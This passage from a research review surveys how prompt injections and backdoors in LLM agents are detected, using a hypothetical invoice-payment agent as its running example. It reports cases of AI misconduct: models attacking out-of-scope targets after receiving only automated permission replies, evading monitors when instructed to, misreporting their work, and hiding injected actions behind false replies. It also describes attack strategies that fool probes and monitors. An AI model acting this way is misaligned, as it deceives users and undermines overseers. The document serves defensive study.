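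The last row of the table suggests that the probes would work poorly for the invoice agent. Invoices consist largely of instructions to human readers, and even the better probe flagged a third of such instructions.

### Presence and control

An agent can read an injected instruction without obeying it, so a detector might measure whether an injection is present or whether it is influencing the response. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested five detectors on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, to see which of the two each detector measured. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. Another model judged every response twice, and an attack counted as successful only if the response visibly did what the attacker wanted. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

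The five detectors read different things:

- PIShield is a probe that its developers designed to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- The J-lens, from Anthropic, translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce. Gupta and Tembey looked for words related to attacks.
- Attention Tracker measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Its score rises when attention moves away from the user's instruction.
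- The role probes of Ye and colleagues measure whether the untrusted text resembles text from a trusted source.
- Dong and colleagues' probe detects exposure to an injection.

Gupta and Tembey compared successful and failed attacks separately with the same harmless inputs. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
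|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probes | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the J-lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three detectors did the opposite. A blatant injection may be easy both for a probe to detect and for the model to reject. On Gemma, PIShield looks like the best detector overall, with an AUROC of 0.935 across all attacks, but much of that score comes from detecting attacks that would have done no harm.

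Gupta and Tembey suggest that detectors do better on successful attacks when they measure something closer to how the model forms its response. Their data can't establish this, because successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or type. Gupta and Tembey also strengthened some attacks with text that presented the attacker's instruction as authoritative. These make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a detector could do well there partly by responding to the added text. But the same split between detectors appears on Qwen, where strengthened attacks make up only 53 of the 800 successes.

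The researchers also had to adapt the detectors to a common format, so the results may not carry over to other formats. But they cite independent support from *BASIS*, another 2026 paper, in which a probe for injections detected them perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on the outcomes reached 0.953.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

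Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 carries an injection, and that a detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. A million documents then give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an injection | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 (about 1%) are real. Even if it caught every injection, the proportion would barely change, because almost all the alarms come from clean documents. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. A test with 1,000 harmless inputs, like Gupta and Tembey's, is too small to measure such a rate.

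Whether 10,098 alarms are a problem depends on how the company handles them. If it blocked every flagged invoice, it would delay thousands of genuine payments. A clerk who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours to check them all. A second program that took one second per alarm would need less than three hours. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, it would leave 98 real alarms and about 100 false ones. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because an unusual but honest invoice could easily cause a false alarm in both.

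Companies use probes in this way, as a first filter that takes little compute. According to Kale and Vishwanath, who cite the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. Google has added probes for other risks to its Gemini models, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, with the threshold at 0.5, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool results to the second check, while theirs would send 74,000. If each second check takes one second, that adds up to 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for theirs. They assumed that 1% of tool results carry an attack, which is more than researchers have estimated for web pages.

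The 99% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because attackers choose what text to send. Dong and colleagues' probes still had AUROCs of at least 0.956 when attackers rewrote their text to make the agent obey, or added a sentence asking the model not to represent the attack internally. But those attackers did not optimise their text against the probe. Kale and Vishwanath cite other work in which attackers did so and made the activations look harmless.

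### Probes on sleeper agents

In April 2024 Anthropic tested whether a probe could tell when one of its sleeper agents was about to misbehave. The main test used a model with the insecure-code backdoor. The researchers built the probe from just two short texts, which asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and gave the answers "no" and "yes". They recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted:

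*d* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

The score for any new prompt was *d* · *h*(prompt). It separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or the trigger. The probe runs before the model writes anything, so an alarm could stop the agent before it acts. But the probe reacts only when the trigger arrives, so it can't warn anyone before then.

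The method's success seems to depend on how prominent the backdoor was in these models' activations. Factual questions unrelated to danger gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions gave 95.3%. A version of Claude 2 without a backdoor showed no such separation. The activations therefore reflected the backdoor strongly enough for even a crude method to find it. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

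A different kind of backdoor might be much harder to notice. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes tests on Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the backdoor's signal travels separately from the activations that normally represent which language the model is using, so a defender who looked there for signs of French would miss it.

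### Finding the trigger in advance

A company that downloads a model would like to find any trigger before giving the model access to its bank account, but past attempts have been discouraging. In a public contest called the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based search recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as randomly sampling sentences.

In February 2026 Microsoft released a scanner for open-weight models that doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, it exploits three tendencies of backdoored models:

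- They tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with special tokens from its conversation format, which often makes it reproduce parts of those examples, and extracts recurring strings as possible triggers.
- A trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the text, and the output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner tests each string for these effects and ranks the results.
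- Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string.

The scanner's paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), reports that such prompting can often recover whole poisoned examples, including the trigger and the intended output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

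The scanner did less well when the backdoor's output varied. With insecure code, for example, it recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested. It might therefore find a backdoor that always sends the same command more easily than one that adapts to each invoice. It also needs the model's files, so it can't check a closed model from outside. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

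Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves. Their own method needs a second model that the auditor trusts, which they trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then ran both models on 518 groups of new prompts and ranked the groups by how much the activations differed.

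One suspect model's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts related to this trigger tended to rise to the top of the list, with a ranking score of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed string, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. One reason may be that few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string. The researchers also made sure that the list included some prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but an auditor couldn't be certain of that.

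All these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without doing so. The auditor subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are of little use, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model give similar rankings. So the auditor also measures a few clean fine-tunes and calculates for each token

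*z* = (*s* − μ) / σ

where *s* is the token's score in the suspect model, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean ones. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method put a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

Khilar showed that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The experiments also covered only an artificial task and models with well under a billion parameters. TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and much worse on large, complex ones. The weights that reveal the trigger also aren't what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all of them to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

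A company that fine-tunes its own invoice agent can meet the requirements of Khilar's method, since it already has the original model and can make clean fine-tunes on other data. The method wouldn't help with a backdoor that was already in the original model, because the subtraction would cancel it out.

Finding what activates a backdoor can be hard even when the malicious behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew the behaviour and wanted to find the trigger, such as a particular year. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. Kaneko's reconstruction theorem doesn't solve this problem because it requires labelled triggers. Some of the backdoors in the mathematical proofs would also escape any efficient inspection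 of the weights.

### Auditing games

Another way to evaluate these tools is to give them to people who don't know what they are looking for. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a secret and other groups try to discover it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether teams of investigators could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates outputs during training, even by exploiting that program's flaws. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not find it.

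The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts that might make the model reveal itself, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into components that people can often interpret. Because these teams had both the weights and the data, it's unclear from the game which mattered more. The training data included documents describing the reward model's flaws, so a text search could turn up strong clues without any analysis of activations. One team's failure is also weak evidence about what black-box auditors can do.

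Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly.

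On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually noted the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence got lost in the averages and the final summary. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and all of them sometimes misbehaved openly. The audit also examined only what the models did and wrote, not their activations. The result is therefore good evidence that the audit can catch a saboteur that isn't trained to hide, but little evidence about whether it can catch a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in testing.

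### Tracing a decision to training data

After a fraudulent payment, the company would want to know which training examples taught the agent to make it. Influence functions estimate how much each example contributed. In principle, one could remove the example, train the model again and see what changed, but doing this for every example would be impossibly expensive. An influence function approximates the effect of giving an example slightly more weight:

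influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, *z* is a training example, and *f* is the quantity to explain, such as the log probability that the model makes the payment. The gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss on *z* changes with each weight, and ∇*f* does the same for *f*. The matrix *H*, which describes the curvature of the total training loss, converts extra emphasis on *z* into a predicted change in the weights. A positive result means the example made the payment more likely.

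For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They could search only part of the pretraining data, and they studied models that had only been pretrained.

Agents add several difficulties:

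- A payment follows from a chain of outputs and tool results. The investigator has to decide which output to explain, and the decisive one may be a note the agent saved months earlier.
- If an injected instruction caused the payment, the training data may contain nothing malicious. The method would then tend to point to ordinary examples that taught the model to follow instructions or call the payment tool.
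- The formula describes a single round of training on a fixed set of data. Agents go through several rounds, and in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training text.
- The calculation needs the weights and the original training data, and few deployers have both.

Poisoning can also make the answer hard to use. If 250 documents plant a backdoor together, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so none will necessarily stand out. In subliminal learning, even a perfect ranking of the training data might give the investigator only lists of harmless-looking numbers.

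The method is best suited to a small fine-tuning set that the company owns. If its agent was fine-tuned on a few thousand past invoices, the company could rank them by their influence on the fraudulent payment and read the top-ranked ones. It could then retrain the model without the suspicious invoices and test it on the invoice that caused the payment.

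## Tests of whether an agent's reasoning and reports reveal an attack

An investigation of a fraudulent payment would probably start with what the agent wrote, because reading it requires very little computing and no access to the model's weights or training data. The invoice agent writes its reasoning before each action and a closing message for the clerk. A person can read both, and a second model can read them for thousands of invoices a day.

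Written reasoning can fail as evidence because the provider withholds or summarises it, or because it leaves out what drove the action. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds two more ways it can fail. The reasoning may contain the relevant information in a form that is hard to understand, or it may be clear but the monitor (the person or program reading it) may still draw the wrong conclusion. Missing information is the most serious of these problems, because reasoning that adds no information beyond the prompt cannot help a monitor.

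### Who can read the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the raw reasoning of their closed models, so a deployer sees at most a summary, which could easily omit the model's passing remark about an odd line in an invoice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that they hope to compare how well raw and summarised reasoning expose injections.

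Outside auditors also depend on the developer for access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model before release. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some of its results with those from the older GPT-5.5.

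When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all external use of the model that involves tools. Its monitoring program reads the inputs, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. If the invoice agent ran on Astra, this program would read reasoning that the company using the agent could not. But the program is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model, and a payment based on a convincing false note may look like the agent doing its job. A company that runs an open-weight model can build its own monitor and give it the list of approved accounts.

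### Hints that change an answer

To test whether a model's reasoning omits what influenced its answer, researchers plant a cue in the prompt and check whether it changes the answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to exam questions, such as a remark about which answer the user favoured. When a cue influenced the answer, they checked whether the model described that influence. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The other two reasoning models they tested also described the influence much more often than ordinary models did.

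Chua and Evans call this promising but note that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness, the extent to which written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Other experiments suggest that the 59% figure is not stable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An attacker's note about a supplier's new bank account looks helpful, so the lower figure may be more relevant, although results on puzzles may not carry over to payments. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) indicates that faithfulness also depends on where and how a cue reaches the model. An injected instruction usually arrives in a document or a tool result, while the cues in Chua and Evans's test were part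 of the question.

Models can also omit their real reasons when there are no artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its two arguments was probably not the real reason for its answer. Reasoning models did better on this test too, but their reasoning was still sometimes unfaithful.

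*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns this into a measurement. Call the prompt *P*, the written reasoning *C* and the answer *A*. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer only by way of the reasoning:

*P* → *C* → *A*

In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut, *P* → *A*. With access to the model's internals, a researcher can block attention from the answer to the prompt, or from the answer to the reasoning, and compare the probabilities of each possible answer:

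- If the probabilities hardly change when the answer can draw only on *C*, the reasoning is complete, meaning that it contains everything in the prompt that mattered.
- If they hardly change when the answer can draw only on *P*, the reasoning wasn't necessary. It may be a justification for an answer that the model would have given anyway.

Earlier researchers had a simpler test of whether the reasoning was necessary. They cut it short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. Either way, the tester has to interfere with the model's reasoning, which a deployer of a closed model can't do.

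Reasoning can also contain a false explanation. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes experiments on a small model, R1-Qwen-7B, in which researchers planted a concept that the user hadn't mentioned. In one case, the user asked for a haiku about a quark and the planted concept was "antibiotic". Even after a warning about the true topic, the model reasoned that the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics, and it wrote a haiku about antibiotics. This wasn't a prompt injection, and larger models may behave differently. But a backdoor also influences a model from the inside, so a backdoored invoice agent asked why it had paid a thief might give an equally sincere-looking but false story about a supplier's correction.

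The hint experiments give a rough idea of how much an investigator can conclude from silence. Suppose a clerk finds an odd payment and initially puts the chance that an injected instruction caused it at 10%. If the reasoning would mention such an instruction 59% of the time, and never mentions one that isn't there, then finding no mention lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.41) / (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9) ≈ 4.4%

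Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent was attacked, and that its reasoning mentions an attack 7% of the time when one occurred and never mentions one otherwise. A mention would then prove that an attack occurred, but the absence of a mention would lower the chance only to 9.4%. Clear reasoning can therefore expose an attack, but silence is weak evidence that none occurred.

### From hints to hidden instructions

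Unlike a hint, an injected instruction usually has to produce a tool call, which appears in the logs whatever the reasoning contains. But copying an account number from a note into a payment is a single easy step that the model may not need to reason about.

Completely faithful reasoning can also look innocent. When the invoice agent follows in June the false note it saved in March, it might reason that its notes give a new bank account for this supplier, so the payment should go there. That would fully and accurately explain why the agent paid the thief. But because the agent was deceived, its reasoning wouldn't reveal the theft to a monitor that had no independent record of the supplier's bank details.

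In other cases the model recognises that something is wrong and acts anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did this in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools, and a program that checked the model's text before running the tool might have stopped those calls. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found similar behaviour without any injected instruction. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen because misbehaviour was more likely, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets were within the rules, but it still often attacked ones that weren't. It sometimes asked for permission, received only automated replies and went ahead anyway. In some of those cases it identified the replies as automated in its raw reasoning, which the tool log alone would not have revealed.

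These cases show that reasoning can contain the warning a monitor needs, but not how often it does when an injection succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues, who collected thousands of successful injections, call it an open question whether monitoring the full reasoning or probing activations could catch attacks that the agent's reply conceals.

### Whether reasoning stays informative

Researchers call reasoning monitorable if it contains enough information for a monitor to predict or detect misbehaviour. The reasoning doesn't have to be perfectly faithful, since it can leave out several influences on a decision and still include the sentence that reveals the misbehaviour. If an agent has been deceived, even a faithful account of its decision may contain no warning.

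*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, UK AISI and other organisations, describes monitoring models' written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The opportunity exists because models do much of their work on difficult tasks in readable text. An agent that had to find the company's bank credentials, choose an account and hide what it had done would probably have to write some of this down. The opportunity is fragile because nothing forces future models to work this way. If a model could do the same task without writing anything, a monitor could check only its actions.

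OpenAI has done the most systematic measurements. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test. In intervention tests, which resemble the hint experiments, researchers change something and check whether a monitor can detect the effect. Process tests concern how the model reached its result, and outcome-property tests concern whether the result has a certain property, such as a deliberate flaw. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. OpenAI later published datasets and code for these tests so that other developers could report comparable results. It also added results for several older models to those models' system cards.

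OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that this limitation is reassuring because a model that can't easily shape its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. That reassurance no longer holds for Astra. Forkast, a news site, reports from the system card that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its own reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. UK AISI's evaluations also suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it in training.

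OpenAI compared a monitor that read only the inputs and the reasoning, one that read everything except the reasoning, and one that read it all. It concluded that highly destructive actions would often be obvious without seeing the reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to recognise, because deliberately poor work can look exactly like an honest failure. If the invoice agent paid an unapproved account, that would be easy to spot from its actions alone, but it would be much harder to notice that it was checking one supplier's invoices less carefully than the others.

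The worst results came from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do rather than how it normally behaves. But an attacker's instruction could include a similar request, so a deployer can't dismiss these results just because the model is well behaved.

The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training for monitorability improved it in several settings, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper says further work is needed to show how well the gains survive later training and deliberate evasion.

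### Attacks that leave no sign in the reply

The clerk sees the agent's closing message, but models sometimes write false messages even without an attacker. OpenAI tested this with coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, for example by claiming checks they hadn't done. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra.

The largest study of what an agent's reply conceals during an attack comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company. Dziemian and colleagues built 41 scenarios with help from AI developers and UK AISI: 18 for agents that use tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Over three weeks, 464 people tried to hijack 13 models for a share of $40,000. In one scenario, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. Another customer's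 review contained a hidden instruction to post a one-star review instead and report that the five-star review had been posted.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which two checks decided whether an attack had worked. A program compared the agent's tool calls or actions with the harmful action the attacker had to produce. A language model then graded the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and an attack had to pass all of them. One criterion was always that the reply gave the user no sign of the injection or the harmful action, and some scenarios also required a false explanation. The paper presents passing both checks as the rule for the whole competition, but it reports that 32 scenarios used both, 7 checked only the action and 2 checked only the reply.

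After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates across models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives figures for four of the models. Its third column covers only attacks that got the agent to take the harmful action.

| Model | Attack success rate | Harmful actions whose reply also passed | Written reasoning |
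|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | On |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | On |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | Off |

When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply failed the check roughly three times out of four, so a careful reader would often have had some clue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies failed about half the time. These rates don't show how often ordinary attacks would stay hidden, because the participants were trying to hide theirs and some replies failed without disclosing the attack, for example by giving an unconvincing excuse.

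Unlike a stranger, the attackers could also read the whole conversation before writing their instruction, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Skill was very uneven, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Gray Swan sells tests and monitoring for agents, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it has shared the full data with the British and American government institutes for AI security.

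The competition provides no evidence about whether reasoning would have exposed these attacks, because the organisers turned reasoning off for most models and told the grader to ignore any that remained. They did find some evidence that reasoning affects resistance: when they reran 2,449 of the successful attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. The most successful of the 27 strategies they identified was text that imitated a model's own reasoning, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that style can outweigh role labels.

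### Injection rates in system cards

Developers now use attacks from this competition to test new models. OpenAI tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its 2026 competitions, and Anthropic has published results from a similar Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. These are the estimated chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

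| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The two companies may not have used the same attacks or safeguards, so comparisons within each company are more reliable than comparisons between them. The table also predates the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out in November.

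Astra's 8.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's identical rate in the competition measure different things. Gemini's rate is per attempt. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have about a 74% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁵). The attacks used on Astra had also already worked against at least one model, while the competition's rate includes every attack idea that failed. Newer models are clearly much harder to hijack with known attacks.

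OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in the company's own test of indirect injection, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI also uses this approach to train its models to resist injections. The test may therefore favour Astra, and the Gray Swan result is the better guide to unfamiliar attacks. In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, though it engaged with the board in 27% of runs.

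Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will face, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. But attackers don't choose at random, and Anthropic's earlier results varied widely with the test. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards on. The 31% in the title is for the same model in a browser without safeguards. In the Gray Swan test, an attacker given 15 attempts against that model had a 5.5% chance of succeeding.

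## Tests of defences that do not depend on seeing inside

A hijack rate of 2% is alarming if the agent can empty a bank account, but much less so if it can only pay approved suppliers. Some security researchers therefore argue that a deployer can make an agent safe enough even without a way to tell whether an attacker has hijacked it. The deployer assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and uses ordinary software to limit the consequences. A rule that rejects payments to unknown accounts works the same way whether the request came from a hidden instruction, a backdoor or a mistake. People can also read and test such a rule, which they can't do with the model's weights.

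The argument holds only if the deployer can say in advance which actions are acceptable and the agent can still do its job within those limits.

### Permissions and allow-lists

Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and purchase orders and request payments, but it doesn't need to change the company's bank account password. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this principle to coding agents. The software around the model holds permissions for particular files and commands, and the model can't add to them. An injected instruction can still change which actions the agent requests, but the software runs only those the permissions cover. This doesn't fully protect secrets, because an agent with permission to read one file and write to another can copy secrets from the first to the second.

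An allow-list restricts where money or data can go. In *The Same Zero* (2026), an agent worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, and software blocked any transfer to an account outside a list of six. Over 576 attacks, the success rate fell from 4.3% to 0.5%, and the share of users' tasks that the agent completed fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. The three attacks that still succeeded changed the user's password, which a list of accounts does not prevent. They would have failed against an invoice agent that had no tool for changing passwords.

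*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) notes another gap in the same benchmark. A list of payees stops payments to strangers, but an injected instruction can still make the agent pay a listed biller twice. The list also has to change when a supplier changes banks, so an attacker who can get an account onto it doesn't need to hijack the agent. The invoice agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the list.

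### Labels that follow the data

An allow-list takes no account of where a request came from. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the agent uses it. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command line for agents built on this idea, uses two kinds of label. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When software combines two values *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both of them were, and

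readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

so only people who may read both values may read the result. The software then checks the labels before each action. Under the confidentiality rule, data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Under the integrity rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the agent may not take a consequential action, such as emailing an outside address, while its context contains untrusted text.

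Labels could stop the theft that began with a false note in March. If the note keeps the "untrusted" label of the email it came from, the software can block the June payment to the account named in the note, even though the agent wrote the note itself and nothing in it looks suspicious.

But the integrity rule is too strict for the invoice agent as it stands. Every invoice is untrusted, so reading one would block all payments. A better design keeps the invoice text away from the model that decides what to do.

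### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use one model for planning and another for reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts in detail. On the morning's invoices, it would work like this:

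1. The clerk asks the agent to pay the invoices that match their purchase orders. A planner model reads this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no invoices.
2. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches each invoice, extracts the supplier's name and the amount, looks up the purchase order and the approved account, and pays if everything matches.
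3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the text of each invoice in a variable that the planner never sees.
4. To extract the name and the amount, the interpreter calls a second, quarantined model. This model reads the invoice but has no tools, and it can only fill in the fields the program asked for.
5. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
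6. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the call and the tags and then allows or blocks it.

An instruction hidden in an invoice can still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before anyone opened the invoice.

The policies deal with false data. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an example rule that blocks a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop a payment to an account number taken from an invoice, but it would also stop almost every honest payment, because the amount comes from the invoice too. A company would need a looser rule, such as allowing any amount up to the total on the purchase order.

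### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. "Provable" means that the protection follows from the design, as long as the interpreter and the policies are correct, and doesn't depend on how a model reacts to particular attacks. An earlier version of their paper gave 67%, the figure that Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite. Later tests found larger costs:

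| Test | Setting | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | AgentDojo | 77% | 84% undefended |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 | None undefended |
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | AgentDojo, adapted code | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw |
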